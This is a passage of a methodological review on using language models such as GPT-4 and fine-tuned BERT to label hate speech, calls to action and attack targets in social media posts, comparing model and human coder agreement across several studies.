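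### Election posts and Bangla comments

The trained assistants' labels in the Swiss study give a clear standard for judging the model, which many other tests lack. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 100,000 X posts about the 2024 US election and had six models, including GPT-4o, label them for hate speech, conspiracy theories and three other categories. For comparison, 34 Mechanical Turk workers labelled 1,000 of the posts, with three workers on each.

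| Mean or single kappa | Hate speech | Conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the workers' majority label | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Pairs of workers | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Pairs of models | 0.62 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o appears to do better than the workers, but the comparison favours it because a majority label contains less random error than one worker's label and is therefore easier to agree with. A fairer test would compare each worker's labels with the other workers' majority label on the same posts.

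The high agreement between models doesn't prove that their labels are right, because the models may share assumptions about hate speech that the workers do not. The workers' labels also varied with their politics. Those further to the right labelled somewhat more posts as hate speech. Only three of the 34 workers were Republicans, so a different group might have produced different reference labels. The definition of hate speech was also unusual because it included false statements that damage a person's reputation, which many codebooks would put under another label or leave out.

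In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026), three graduate students with knowledge of the subject labelled 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube as offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. The majority decided each label. Seventeen models then labelled the comments zero-shot, each prompted to answer as an annotator with a particular identity, such as a woman, a Hindu or a politician.

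According to the paper's tables, GPT-4o mini's kappa with the students' majority label was between 0.56 and 0.71, depending on the identity. Llama-3.3-70B scored between 0.72 and 0.77, and GPT-3.5 scored no higher than 0.25. The paper's text sometimes gives different values from its tables, such as a kappa of 0.42 instead of 0.60 for GPT-4o mini as a politician.

GPT-4o mini changed about 10% of its labels when the prompt described it as a politician instead of a non-politician. For GPT-3.5, the difference between a journalist and a non-journalist was 31%. The assigned identity should have made no difference, because the comments and the label options stayed the same. A role in the prompt, such as the moderator's role that Matter and colleagues gave GPT-4, may therefore affect the labels and needs testing like any other instruction.

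Some of the disagreement probably came from the labels, because "offensive" and "harmful" are hard to tell apart. When Hasan and colleagues removed labels one after another in a test with smaller models, the scores improved, and removing "offensive" helped most.

### Errors or ambiguous rules?

Overlapping labels make every score in this section harder to interpret. If the rules allow two answers, a model that chooses a different one from the human coder has not necessarily made a mistake. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* mainly argues that much apparent error, by both people and models, is really ambiguity in the text or the codebook.

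The researchers took one yes/no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random. Thirteen models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5, answered the questions using the same codebooks as three political science doctoral students, who were also the paper's authors. The students had no training for the tasks and did not discuss difficult texts, so that they would have no more information about the rules than the models had. In addition, 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts each.

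The students' agreement with one another varied widely. Their alpha was 0.87 on negative campaigning but slightly below zero on emotive rhetoric. On the seven questions where they agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral-7B agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

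Similar averages could still hide different mistakes, so the researchers also looked at individual texts. They set aside one student's labels and checked whether the other two students agreed on each text. On the more reliable questions, the models matched the third student 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. Some texts were therefore harder for everyone, since random slips of attention by two students would not have predicted how often the models matched the third.

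Specialists also disagreed more often on the difficult texts. Five of them labelled 20 texts each for two of the questions. They agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% on texts where the models disagreed.

The researchers then rewrote one vague codebook for deciding whether an adviser's statement in a Cold War crisis concerned the adversary's domestic politics. They clarified the definitions, specified what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Having written the new rules must have helped the students, but the models had only the text. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

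On this basis, the paper recommends the following procedure:

1. Write a clear codebook and apply it by hand to a small random sample. Revise the rules that cause trouble.
2. Run several models on further texts, and have people read the ones on which the models disagree. Drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. Keep revising the codebook until clearer wording no longer helps.
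3. Label the full collection, and report a range instead of a single figure if some texts remain ambiguous.

The range for the share of abusive posts comes from counting all the ambiguous posts first as harmless and then as abusive. If 150 of 1,000 posts are clearly abusive, 750 are clearly harmless, and 100 could be either, the share is between 15% and 25%. People can't check every post in a large collection for ambiguity, so researchers estimate it from disagreement between models. They then correct the estimate using human judgements of a random subset.

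### Ambiguity in abuse labels

None of the 14 questions asked about abuse, and the students are a poor substitute for trained coders. According to the paper, a trained team would probably have agreed more often, and the results do not show how models compare with trained experts. Matter and colleagues' two coders agreed with each other more than with GPT-4, but they had the chance to settle questions that the prompt left open. Neither study can separate the value of training from that of better written rules.

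Parts of the argument seem to apply to abuse. The Swiss experts initially disagreed on a fifth of the comments, even though they had written the study's definition of hate speech. Human coders agreed with each other much more when using Hou's explicit criteria for aggressive tweets, as coders did with the clearer Cold War codebook.

A post can be difficult to label without being ambiguous. Most disagreements between Jikeli and colleagues' coders came from oversights and missing context, not from the rules. People may disagree about a tweet that makes sense only after the reader opens a link, and so may models, but the tweet still has a right answer under the codebook. Rewriting the rules would not help with such a tweet, and reporting it as ambiguous would make the final range wider than necessary.

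The direction of the errors is a bigger problem. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 106 Swiss comments and missed 12, and GPT-5-mini also made more false alarms than misses on HateBench. Ambiguity could explain where these errors occur, if the models treat most doubtful posts as harmful and the human coders don't, but the errors would still inflate the count of abuse. On the incel forum, the model consistently labelled fewer posts violent when it worked in larger batches. The posts that changed labels may well have been borderline, but the codebook was the same in every run.

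Shared errors also weaken the recommended procedure. If several models flag the same harmless post, it never reaches a human reader because the models agree. The basic calculation of the range doesn't account for these errors, because it assumes that the labels on unambiguous posts are correct. Running one model repeatedly would be no better at finding such posts. Umansky and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini three times on each comment and took the majority label, but its answers hardly varied, and the 106 false alarms remained.

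For abuse labels, people should therefore also read a random sample of the posts on which the models agree, including posts that every model flagged and posts that none did. They should label these posts before seeing the models' answers, with access to the thread and any links. They can still spend their remaining effort on posts where the models disagree, which are the most likely to expose a gap in the codebook.

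## Errors about calls to action

A call to action urges readers to do something, lawful or not. "Vote on Sunday" is a lawful appeal, while "Burn it down tonight" may be incitement. Grammar is not a reliable way to identify these calls, because imperatives have other uses. "Lock them up!" may be a slogan that no reader could carry out, and "Go and boil your head" is only an insult.

A call to action also doesn't need an imperative. *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* (Felser, Spranger and Siegel, 2025) describes a German tweet saying that, for the sake of world peace, nobody in Islamic State should survive. Human coders labelled it a call to action, but even the best software had trouble with posts like this.

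*Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media* (Pera and Aiello, 2025) sorts Reddit comments about causes such as climate protest into four kinds. One kind is a call to action, which urges others to join in. The other three resemble calls, but they name a problem or propose a solution, state the writer's own intention to act, or report something the writer has already done.

Pera and Aiello's crowd workers had to choose one label per comment, and the instructions ranked intentions and reports above calls. A comment such as "I marched on Saturday, come along next week" would therefore count as a report, and the call in it would not be recorded. A team that wants to count calls needs a separate question about them. Even with a detailed codebook, agreement between Pera and Aiello themselves reached an alpha of only 0.69 on their first 80 comments.

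### Three questions in one label

Codebooks often merge three questions: whether a post calls for anything, what it calls for, and whether that is harmful. The first concerns the language of the post and the second its content. The third depends on a policy or a law. Some translated tweets from the GermEval task show how the answers can diverge:

| Tweet | Is there a call? | What does it ask for? | Is it harmful? |
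|---|---|---|---|
| "Abolish AWO" (a German welfare organisation) | Yes | Closing an organisation | No, it is a lawful demand |
| An appeal to bring ten people to a demonstration | Yes | Attending a protest | Not in itself |
| "just run them over" | Yes | Killing or injuring people | Yes |
| "Yes, I like them best dead too" | No | Nothing | Yes, it approves of killing |
| "Donate a steak knife set" | Probably | A gift, or a hint at a stabbing | Impossible to tell without the thread |

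With a single label for "harmful call to action", a reviewer can't tell why the model flagged the post about the demonstration. The model may have misidentified the request, or identified it correctly and misapplied the policy. These errors need different corrections. Hou's scoring of imperatives as aggressive also merges what a post requests with whether the request is harmful, though in a different way.

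### The GermEval tweets

GermEval is a series of shared tasks, competitions in which teams build software to label the same German texts. The 2025 task used 11,551 tweets from the network of a right-wing extremist group, written between December 2014 and July 2016. One subtask asked whether a tweet contained a call to action, which the organisers defined as a command or request to perform a specific action or behaviour. The action could be a crime or a legitimate demonstration.

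Another subtask was to decide whether a tweet expressed a disturbingly positive attitude towards violence, which included trivialising, supporting, glorifying, inciting or announcing it. A third subtask concerned attacks on the democratic order.

The coders were 88 students and research assistants in digital forensics. Each labelled about 500 tweets using detailed guidelines, and four coders independently labelled each tweet. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two coders) of 0.39 for calls and 0.38 for violence. Felser and colleagues attribute this to the coders' inexperience, the difficulty of the tasks and differences in personal judgement.

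Agreement on the full collection was probably even lower, because the organisers calculated kappa only after removing tweets without a majority label and, for calls, tweets that most coders felt unable to judge. This removed about 15% of the collection from the calls subtask, leaving 9,822 tweets.

Calls to action made up 9.7% of the remaining tweets. Nine teams entered the subtask, and the best run, which used a German language model fine-tuned on the labelled tweets, reached a macro-F1 of 0.87. Another fine-tuned German model had the best score on violence, also 0.87.

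Macro-F1 makes the result for calls look better than it is, because half of the score comes from the much easier label "no call". A program that labelled every tweet "no call" would still score 0.47. The winning run's published precision and recall imply that it missed 66 of the 289 calls in the test set and wrongly flagged 71 other tweets. Its F1 for calls alone was therefore about 0.77.

Calls without an imperative caused difficulty, and so did very short ones such as "shoot!!!". *nymera@GermEval Shared Task 2025* (Köpcke, 2025) gives more examples of borderline tweets. Köpcke entered two versions of the same system, one trained on 100 extra calls written by GPT-4o. The versions disagreed on 73 test tweets, although their macro-F1 scores were 0.83 with the extra calls and 0.84 without.

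With the extra calls, the system began to label "then there will be fighting!" as a call, although it could equally be a threat or a prediction. It stopped labelling as a call a sarcastic suggestion that employment agency staff might be made to work. Labels changed from "no call" to "call" in 34 cases and from "call" to "no call" in 39, so the total number of calls fell by only five.

Köpcke describes the subtask as finding calls "inciting harmful acts", which is narrower than the organisers' definition. The organisers wanted software to find all calls so that people could then separate legitimate protests from incitement to violence. They also cite a warning that authoritarian governments could suppress protests with software that detects calls for them. A team that treats every detected call as harmful skips the step in which people check what each post asks for.

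### Prompting and fine-tuning

Three researchers at the University of Augsburg compared the two main ways of using a language model on these tweets. Göttfert, Huber and Mariani (2025), in *NLPeace@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model, and prompted the open model Mixtral-8x7B with four labelled examples. Their macro-F1 scores on the test set were as follows:

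| | Calls to action | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned German BERT | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Prompted Mixtral | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Prompting's apparent failure on calls to action tells us little about how well Mixtral could have applied the actual definition, because the prompt for that subtask was about whether the tweet contained hate speech and didn't mention calls to action. A tweet can contain either one without the other. An invitation to a demonstration, for example, need not be hateful. For violence, where the prompt described the right label, the gap was only 0.05.

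Göttfert and colleagues describe errors in the prompts and in the form of the answers, but they do not analyse which kinds of calls to action the models missed. The models sometimes added punctuation or wrote full sentences when the prompt asked for a single word. In a preliminary test, Qwen2.5-32B, another open model, scored 0.46 on calls to action with a prompt that misspelled the answer "FALSE", and 0.52 after the team corrected the spelling.

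Paul's announcement of the second edition, Paul (2026), in *KONVENS 2026*, kept calls to action as a subtask. A team from Nuremberg won it and also ran a fairer comparison, using the same five open models with prompting and with fine-tuning. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, had a large model write candidate prompts for each of the five and kept the one that worked best on a small sample. They then tested on labelled tweets that they had held back from fine-tuning. The table gives the macro-F1 for calls to action, averaged over the best three of five such tests, with the better of two fine-tuning methods:

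| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| LLäMmlein, base version (7) | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| LLäMmlein, chat version (7) | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Ministral (8) | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Phi-4 (14) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128) | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning helped every model, but the gain fell from 0.52 for the weakest to 0.07 for the largest. After fine-tuning, the models performed almost equally well despite their different sizes. Inconsistent human labels may partly explain this, since even a better model can't predict how a divided group of coders will vote. A combination of nine fine-tuned models scored somewhat higher, at 0.90 on the official test set.

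The way prompts were chosen may have put prompting at a disadvantage. The samples contained equal numbers of calls to action and other tweets, whereas only 9% of the full training set were calls. A prompt that led a model to flag too many tweets would have done little harm in the samples but produced many false alarms in the full data.

The 2026 violence subtask separates some of the questions that the 2025 version merged, using six labels that distinguish calling on others to commit violence from being ready to commit it oneself, approving of it and glorifying it. Calls to violence made up 1.2% of the training tweets, compared with 9.1% for calls to action of every kind. Even if every call to violence also counted as a call to action, only about one in eight calls to action would be violent. A researcher who used the number of calls to action to measure incitement would greatly overstate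 it.

The violence labels were also much harder to apply. The Nuremberg team's best system reached a macro-F1 of only 0.55 on the official test. This score is not comparable with the 0.87 from 2025, when there were only two labels. There are now six, and macro-F1 weights them equally, including glorification, which had only 27 training examples. Steigerwald and colleagues do not report a separate score for calls to violence.

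### GPT-4 on election posts

The German teams discussed so far used OpenAI's models only to write extra training tweets, so their scores don't measure GPT-4 as a coder. Achmann-Denkler, Haim and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 directly in *Detecting Calls to Action in Multimodal Content*, using Instagram posts by parties and leading candidates from the two weeks before Germany's 2021 election. They separated the posts into captions, text within images and transcripts of speech.

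Eight students and staff without special expertise and one of the researchers labelled 1,388 of these texts. Coders first had to pass a short quiz on the guidelines. At least three coders labelled each text, and the majority label served as the reference. Agreement between coders, measured by alpha, was 0.67. About 19% of the texts contained a call to action.

Unlike GermEval's definition, the prompt's definition counted only actions that readers could perform themselves, such as voting or clicking a link. "Abolish AWO" would probably not qualify, because an ordinary reader can't abolish a welfare organisation. A system that scores well under one definition could therefore make systematic mistakes under the other.

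Three versions of GPT-4 received the prompt with and without example phrases, such as a slogan telling people to give both their votes to the Christian Democrats. The last column below divides recall by precision, which gives the number of texts the model labelled as calls relative to the human count:

| Model | Examples | Kappa | Precision | Recall | Model's count / human count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
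| GPT-4 | No | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

The original GPT-4 rarely flagged a text without a call to action, but it missed a quarter of the calls when given examples and over a third without them. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern on Swiss newspaper comments, flagging too many. With the same examples as the original GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo found nearly all the calls but raised many false alarms. The original GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had similar kappas, but the original would have undercounted calls by about 21% and Turbo would have overcounted them by 28%.

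The human coders had read the GPT prompt as part of their guidelines, so people and models worked from much the same wording. This probably raised their agreement. A team that writes its prompt separately from its codebook might get lower agreement.

A fine-tuned BERT model had a macro-F1 of 0.93 on a fifth of the texts, slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.91 on nearly all of them. On the texts both had labelled, the two models did equally well on captions, but GPT-4o did worse on text within images. Software had extracted this text, sometimes misreading words or including street signs from the background.

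Fine-tuning thus did better on both the Instagram posts and the extremist tweets, but the large gaps for small open models don't carry over to GPT-4. GPT-4's good scores on campaign posts don't carry over to extremist tweets either, because campaign posts make conventional requests, often in set phrases, that their authors want every reader to recognise. These calls were also lawful, so the test could not show whether GPT-4 can tell a call to protest from incitement.

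The models gave no reasons for their labels. The prompt told them to classify the text sentence by sentence, but Achmann-Denkler and colleagues limited each answer to five tokens, which left room for "True" or "False" but no written steps. It is therefore impossible to tell from a wrong label whether the model missed a request or treated it as not addressed to the reader.

For posts that may contain incitement, a prompt could instruct GPT-4 to quote any call to action and name the action before applying the policy. In an earlier version of the incel study, *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024), Matter and colleagues found GPT-4's explanations of its violence labels a useful point of reference for human coders. A quotation would at least let a coder quickly check whether the call appears in the post.

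## Errors about who or what is attacked

A model can correctly label a post as hostile but misidentify its target (the person, group, institution or argument it attacks). A codebook may distinguish an attack on a statement ("That's a lie") from an attack on its author ("You're a liar"), or criticism of a policy from hostility to a group.

Some studies mainly measure who or what a comment attacks. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, looked for people who comment on the other political side's channels mainly to attack it. They had GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, name the targets of 62,598 highly toxic comments posted after the US presidential debate of September 2024. The 18 categories included individual politicians such as Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and groups such as Democrats and Republicans. For this purpose, knowing that a comment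 is toxic helps little if the target is wrong.

### Seven ways of objecting to a comment

The most detailed evidence about GPT-4's target errors comes from Green, Shea and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance*. They used 560 comments from YouTube and X in which one user tries to stop another from saying something. The comments and categories came from an earlier project on replies to news videos, which Shea, Omapang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond ad hominem attacks*. It distinguishes seven tactics, given here with plainer names where the originals are obscure:

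| Tactic | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attack ("ad hominem") | Attacks the other user with an accusatory label | "racist" |
| Content attack ("content threat") | Dismisses the comment with an accusatory label | "FAKE NEWS!!!!!" |
| Factual objection ("logical disqualification") | Rejects the comment as false or illogical | "Wrong! False. Impossible! Try again." |
| Moral objection ("moral corruption") | Treats the comment as a breach of a moral norm | "BE. BETTER." |
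| Physical threat | Threatens or implies violence towards the user or their group | "you better join a militia because the time for war is coming" |
| Sending away ("space control") | Tells the user to leave or remove the comment | "You don't belong here, please leave" |
| Leaving ("self control") | Announces that the writer is leaving | "I'm leaving" |

The reference labels appear to come from the research team. Two graduate students labelled the original replies after reaching an alpha of 0.60 in a test. Crowd workers then helped test whether outsiders could learn the categories. Each worker took an online tutorial on one tactic and then a six-question quiz. Workers who answered at least five questions correctly then judged whether further replies used that tactic, and Shea and colleagues compared these judgements with the team's labels.

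Green and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o four prompts:

1. The names of the tactics, with one example of each. The model had to choose one tactic.
2. The definitions, with one example of each. The model again had to choose one.
3. The same as the first prompt, but with a "No Match" option.
4. A separate yes/no question about each tactic, with its definition but no example. The model had to give a reason after its answer.

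Averaging the published F1 scores over the seven tactics gives these results:

| Model | Names | Definitions | Names and "No Match" | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

Green and colleagues call GPT-4 the best of the three models and say it did best with the second prompt. But on these averages, GPT-4 did slightly better with names than with definitions, and GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4 on all three prompts that asked for a single tactic. GPT-4 leads only because of the yes/no questions, where GPT-4o scored close to zero on five of the seven tactics.

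### Attacks on the person and on the content

The yes/no questions also produced GPT-4's most striking error. The numbers of "yes" answers below follow from the published precision and recall, and the last column gives the agreement between the crowd workers who passed the quiz:

| Tactic | Precision | Recall | GPT-4's "yes" answers | Reference labels | Workers' alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attack | 0.696 | 0.796 | 309 | 270 | 0.65 |
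| Content attack | 0.172 | 0.736 | 372 | 87 | 0.76 |
| Factual objection | 0.484 | 0.425 | 128 | 146 | 0.63 |
| Moral objection | 0.396 | 0.350 | 53 | 60 | 0.56 |
| Physical threat | 0.682 | 0.882 | 22 | 17 | 0.71 |
| Sending away | 0.470 | 0.975 | 83 | 40 | 0.78 |
| Leaving | 0.826 | 0.704 | 23 | 27 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 identified 64 of the 87 content attacks but also flagged about 308 other replies as content attacks. In total, it flagged two thirds of the collection, more than four times the number in the reference labels.

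According to Green and colleagues, many of these false alarms were personal attacks. One reply read "You're a Trump supporter. How much more dimwitted can you get?" Under the codebook, this is a personal attack because "dimwitted" describes the user. If the reply had called the claim in the user's comment dimwitted, it would have been a content attack. GPT-4 also applied the "content attack" label to a reply that addressed its reader as one of "you traitor Republicans".

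The form of the question probably contributed to the confusion. GPT-4 saw one definition at a time, and the definition of a content attack doesn't exclude insults to the comment's author. Every reply in the collection was an attempt to reject somebody's comment, so a loose reading of the definition would cover nearly all of them. GPT-4 answered "yes" to personal attack 309 times and to content attack 372 times. There were only 560 replies, so it must have given both labels to at least 121 of them. In those cases, it found two targets rather than choosing the wrong one.

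When GPT-4 had to choose one tactic, it made the opposite error. Given the definitions, it found only 7 of the 87 content attacks. It also missed 160 of the 270 personal attacks, but it can have labelled few of these as content attacks, because it used that label only about 11 times. It overused "factual objection", applying it to about 303 replies against 146 in the reference labels. The confusion between person and content therefore arises mainly with the yes/no questions. A team that uses such questions could add the missing exclusion to each definition and test whether precision improves.

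Deciding whether a reply attacks a person seems easier. In *Annotation of Positive vs Negative User Interactions for Social Sign Prediction*, Bombino, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, whether each of 340 comments personally attacked the other user. Five people had labelled each comment, and half of the comments were attacks. The models did well, and their results changed little whether the prompt was minimal, explained who the target had to be, or included examples.

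But many of these attacks were probably obvious. Some of the comments came from "roastme", a Reddit forum where people invite others to insult them, and all five annotators agreed on 57% of the collection. The models also didn't have to decide whether an attack was aimed at the comment instead, which was the harder question for GPT-4.

### What GPT-4's reasons revealed

Green and colleagues read the reasons GPT-4 gave for its yes/no answers and described four problems. They illustrated each problem with one or two comments but didn't count how often it occurred.

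GPT-4 missed some coded insults. "Let's go Brandon" is a euphemism for a vulgar insult to Joe Biden, and the human coders treated a tweet containing it as a personal attack. GPT-4 answered that the writer seemed to be cheering for somebody named Brandon.

GPT-4 also had trouble with acronyms and emojis. One reply began "Oh stfu and go away" ("stfu" means "shut the fuck up") and added that the writer cared more about murder and crime rates than about being called racist. The coders labelled the reply as sending the other user away, but GPT-4 labelled it a content attack, apparently because of words such as "murder" and "racist". GPT-4 gave the same label to a reply with several clown and sheep emojis, which the coders took as insults to the other user.

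The third problem was that GPT-4 confused attacks on the person and attacks on the content, as in the reply to the Trump supporter. This overlaps with the first two problems, because a model that doesn't recognise an insult can hardly identify its target.

The fourth error was inconsistent reasoning. A tweet read "Thomas Jefferson predicted this and said we'd need regular revolution. I'm ready." The coders labelled it a physical threat. GPT-4 did not, writing that the tweet "implies a readiness for drastic action" but does not threaten or imply violence towards a specific person or their in-group. Green and colleagues call this a contradiction.

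However, the two halves of GPT-4's reason are compatible, because someone can be ready for a revolution without threatening the person they are answering. GPT-4's wording closely follows the codebook, which requires a threat against the other user or their group. The coders may have assumed that the revolution would be against the other user's side, while GPT-4 required an explicit target. This may therefore be another disagreement about the target rather than a failure of logic.

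### How fair the comparison with people is

Green and colleagues compare GPT-4's F1 scores with the crowd workers' alphas, but the alphas measure how much the workers agreed with one another, not with the team's labels. GPT-4's F1 of 0.76 on replies announcing that the writer is leaving, compared with the workers' alpha of 0.72, therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 matched the workers.

Accuracy allows a more direct comparison. Workers who passed the quiz on content attacks agreed with the research team 94% of the time. GPT-4's precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 41%, while answering "no" every time would have achieved 84%. The workers judged a curated set of replies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

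The workers' good result also comes from a small, selected group. Only 16 of the 50 people who took the tutorial on content attacks passed the quiz, the lowest rate for any tactic, compared with 42 of 51 for personal attacks. Most people found the distinction hard to learn, and the study kept only those who passed. GPT-4 received the definition but no tutorial or quiz.

Neither GPT-4 nor the graduate students saw the comment that each reply answered. The students worked without these comments so that their opinion of whether an objection was justified wouldn't influence the label. The missing comments therefore can't explain why GPT-4 did worse than the coders, but they make some of the reference labels less certain, since the meaning of a reply such as "liar" may depend on what came before.

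The way the team labeled replies with several tactics may have lowered GPT-4's scores. While developing the categories, the coders recorded only the first tactic in each reply, so "Hey racist, get out of here" counted as a personal attack even though it also tells the user to leave. The 560 replies in the later test had 647 reference labels, so some had more than one. If others kept only the first, GPT-4 would have been marked wrong for correctly identifying the second tactic. This could explain some of the 44 extra replies it flagged as sending people away, a category in which it found 39 of 40 cases. The prompts that asked for one tactic per reply were bound to miss some of the 647 labels, because they allowed only 560 answers.

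The paper's text swaps the second prompt's F1 scores for personal attacks and content attacks. It also gives the workers' alpha for content attacks as 0.78 instead of 0.76. Neither error affects the main finding.

### Targeting language on Reddit

With some codebooks, coders first decide whether a comment targets anyone at all. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, looked for inappropriate language directed at a person or group in threads from forums that Reddit had banned. The three researchers acted as the experts and labelled 209 comments and 39 thread titles, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.58. They settled their differences by discussion and majority vote.

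The model was text-davinci-003, an older model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, though the paper calls it ChatGPT. It marked 188 of the 248 items (about 75%) as targeting, while the experts marked 136 (55%). The model missed only 9 of the experts' cases but wrongly flagged 61 items, and its kappa with their final labels was 0.40. All three experts had independently disagreed with the model on 37 of those 61 items.

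Many of the false alarms were neutral remarks, including one that compared versions of the Boeing 747 used as the US president's plane. Others were jokes, such as "Ouch, epic burn, my friend." The model also flagged a comment that used crude, offensive words to ask why somebody cared about other men's sexuality, but the experts didn't think it attacked anyone.

The model did even worse at judging whether the target was part of the conversation. It labeled 179 targets as outside the conversation and only 9 as inside it, while the experts on average labeled about 60 as outside and 70 as inside. A moderator who relied on the model's labels would have missed most attacks by one user on another.

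Agreement on the type of target was higher when the comment named a familiar group. Among comments that both the model and the experts judged to target someone, kappa was 0.66 for sexual orientation and for religion, but about zero for disability and for famous people. The experts counted insults such as "moron" and "dullard" under disability, though not everyone understands these words that way. The model used that category only once. In one comment, "he" referred to Donald Trump, whom nobody had named, and the model failed to recognise the target as a famous person.

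Indirect references also cause errors in newer systems. In *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian posts, 35% of the hateful posts had an implicit target, but these posts accounted for about 58% of the errors that a model trained on the collection made in identifying targets. If all the errors were on hateful posts, an implicit target was about two and a half times as likely to cause an error as an explicit one.

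Offensive words are much easier to identify than targets. *Content Moderation in Online Platforms* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2024), an earlier study of the same Reddit threads, found high agreement between people and ChatGPT on which words were swear words, slurs or other profanity. ChatGPT's kappa with the experts was 0.88 on whether a comment contained any such words, more than double its score for targeting.

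### Revising the Reddit prompt

The same researchers then tried to improve the result in *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (2025). They compared six new versions with the experts' labels for the 248 items:

| Version | Main change | Kappa | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | text-davinci-003, three labels (inside, outside, not targeting) | 0.40 | 61 | 9 |
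| 1 | GPT-4, two labels (targeting, not targeting) | 0.62 | 37 | 9 |
| 2 | Instructions in numbered steps | 0.61 | 37 | 10 |
| 3 | Question whether the text "clearly targets or attacks" someone | 0.65 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 | GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 | 0.54 | 16 | 41 |
| 5 | GPT-4 again, with less randomness | 0.65 | 27 | 16 |
| 6 | Randomness at the minimum | 0.66 | 27 | 14 |

Nearly all the improvement came with the first new version of the prompt, and it consisted entirely of fewer false alarms. The researchers attribute it to the newer model and the simpler labels, but they had also changed the question. The original prompt asked whether a comment targeted a person or group, and the first new version asked whether it did so "inappropriately". The experts had counted only inappropriate targeting, so this change may have removed some of the false alarms. Testing each change separately could show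 how much each one contributed.

The third version made GPT-4 more cautious. It removed ten false alarms but added six misses. Reducing the randomness had almost no effect.

The final kappa of 0.66 with the experts' majority label is higher than the experts' average agreement with each other, but a majority label is easier to match than a single expert's. The researchers also developed the prompts on the same 248 items. When they applied the last version to the full collection of 2,637 items, the kappa with the majority label of five crowd workers was 0.52.

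GPT-4 was worse at detecting targeting than inappropriate language, even when it had the same context for both. It received 17 comments that were inappropriate and also targeted someone, along with the preceding conversation, and had to judge each comment on both counts. It recognised the inappropriate language in 16 comments but the targeting in only 8. A confusing prompt, in which "True" meant that a comment was inappropriate but "False" meant that it targeted someone, may explain part of the gap.

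### GPT-4o's near-zero scores

GPT-4o did very poorly on the Reddit data when Green and colleagues asked it yes/no questions. It identified none of the physical threats and none of the moral objections, and its F1 was 0.014 on factual objections, 0.061 on content attacks and 0.071 on replies that announced the writer's exit. Green and colleagues suggest that its additional training may have made it too specialised for the task. But GPT-4o reached an F1 between 0.86 and 0.91 on the same physical threats when it had to choose one tactic, so it was clearly able to recognise them.

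GPT-4o may require stronger evidence before it answers "yes". On Reddit, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o raised the number of missed items from 16 to 41 with the same prompt. However, that change is much smaller than a drop to zero.

Alternatively, the software may have misread GPT-4o's answers. The yes/no prompt specified "Yes" or "No", a semicolon and then a reason, and a script written for this exact format can fail if the model adds a word or formats its answer differently. Barbarestani and colleagues describe similar faults in their own work. In one test, a reply without a recognisable answer kept the previous comment's label. In the run on the full collection, 39 items without a usable answer were counted as targeting.

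A formatting fault may have caused GPT-4o's near-zero scores, but GPT-4o still scored 0.60 on sending people away and 0.46 on personal attacks. The fault might have affected only some of the tactics, since each had its own question. Reading a few dozen of GPT-4o's original replies would probably show whether this happened. Until then, the near-zero scores are weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4 at this task.

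## Telling criticism, stereotype and abuse apart

A codebook for hostile posts usually separates criticism, stereotypes and abuse. Criticism objects to a policy, an institution or how someone does their job. A stereotype attributes a trait to a whole group, and abuse insults or degrades a person or group. Platforms generally allow harsh criticism. A model that mistakes it for abuse could lead a platform to remove lawful political speech or a researcher to overstate how much abuse there is.

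One sentence can carry two of these labels, as some invented posts about homelessness show:

| Post | Criticism | Stereotype | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council has wasted the shelter budget." | Yes | No | No |
| "Homeless people don't want to work." | No | Yes | No |
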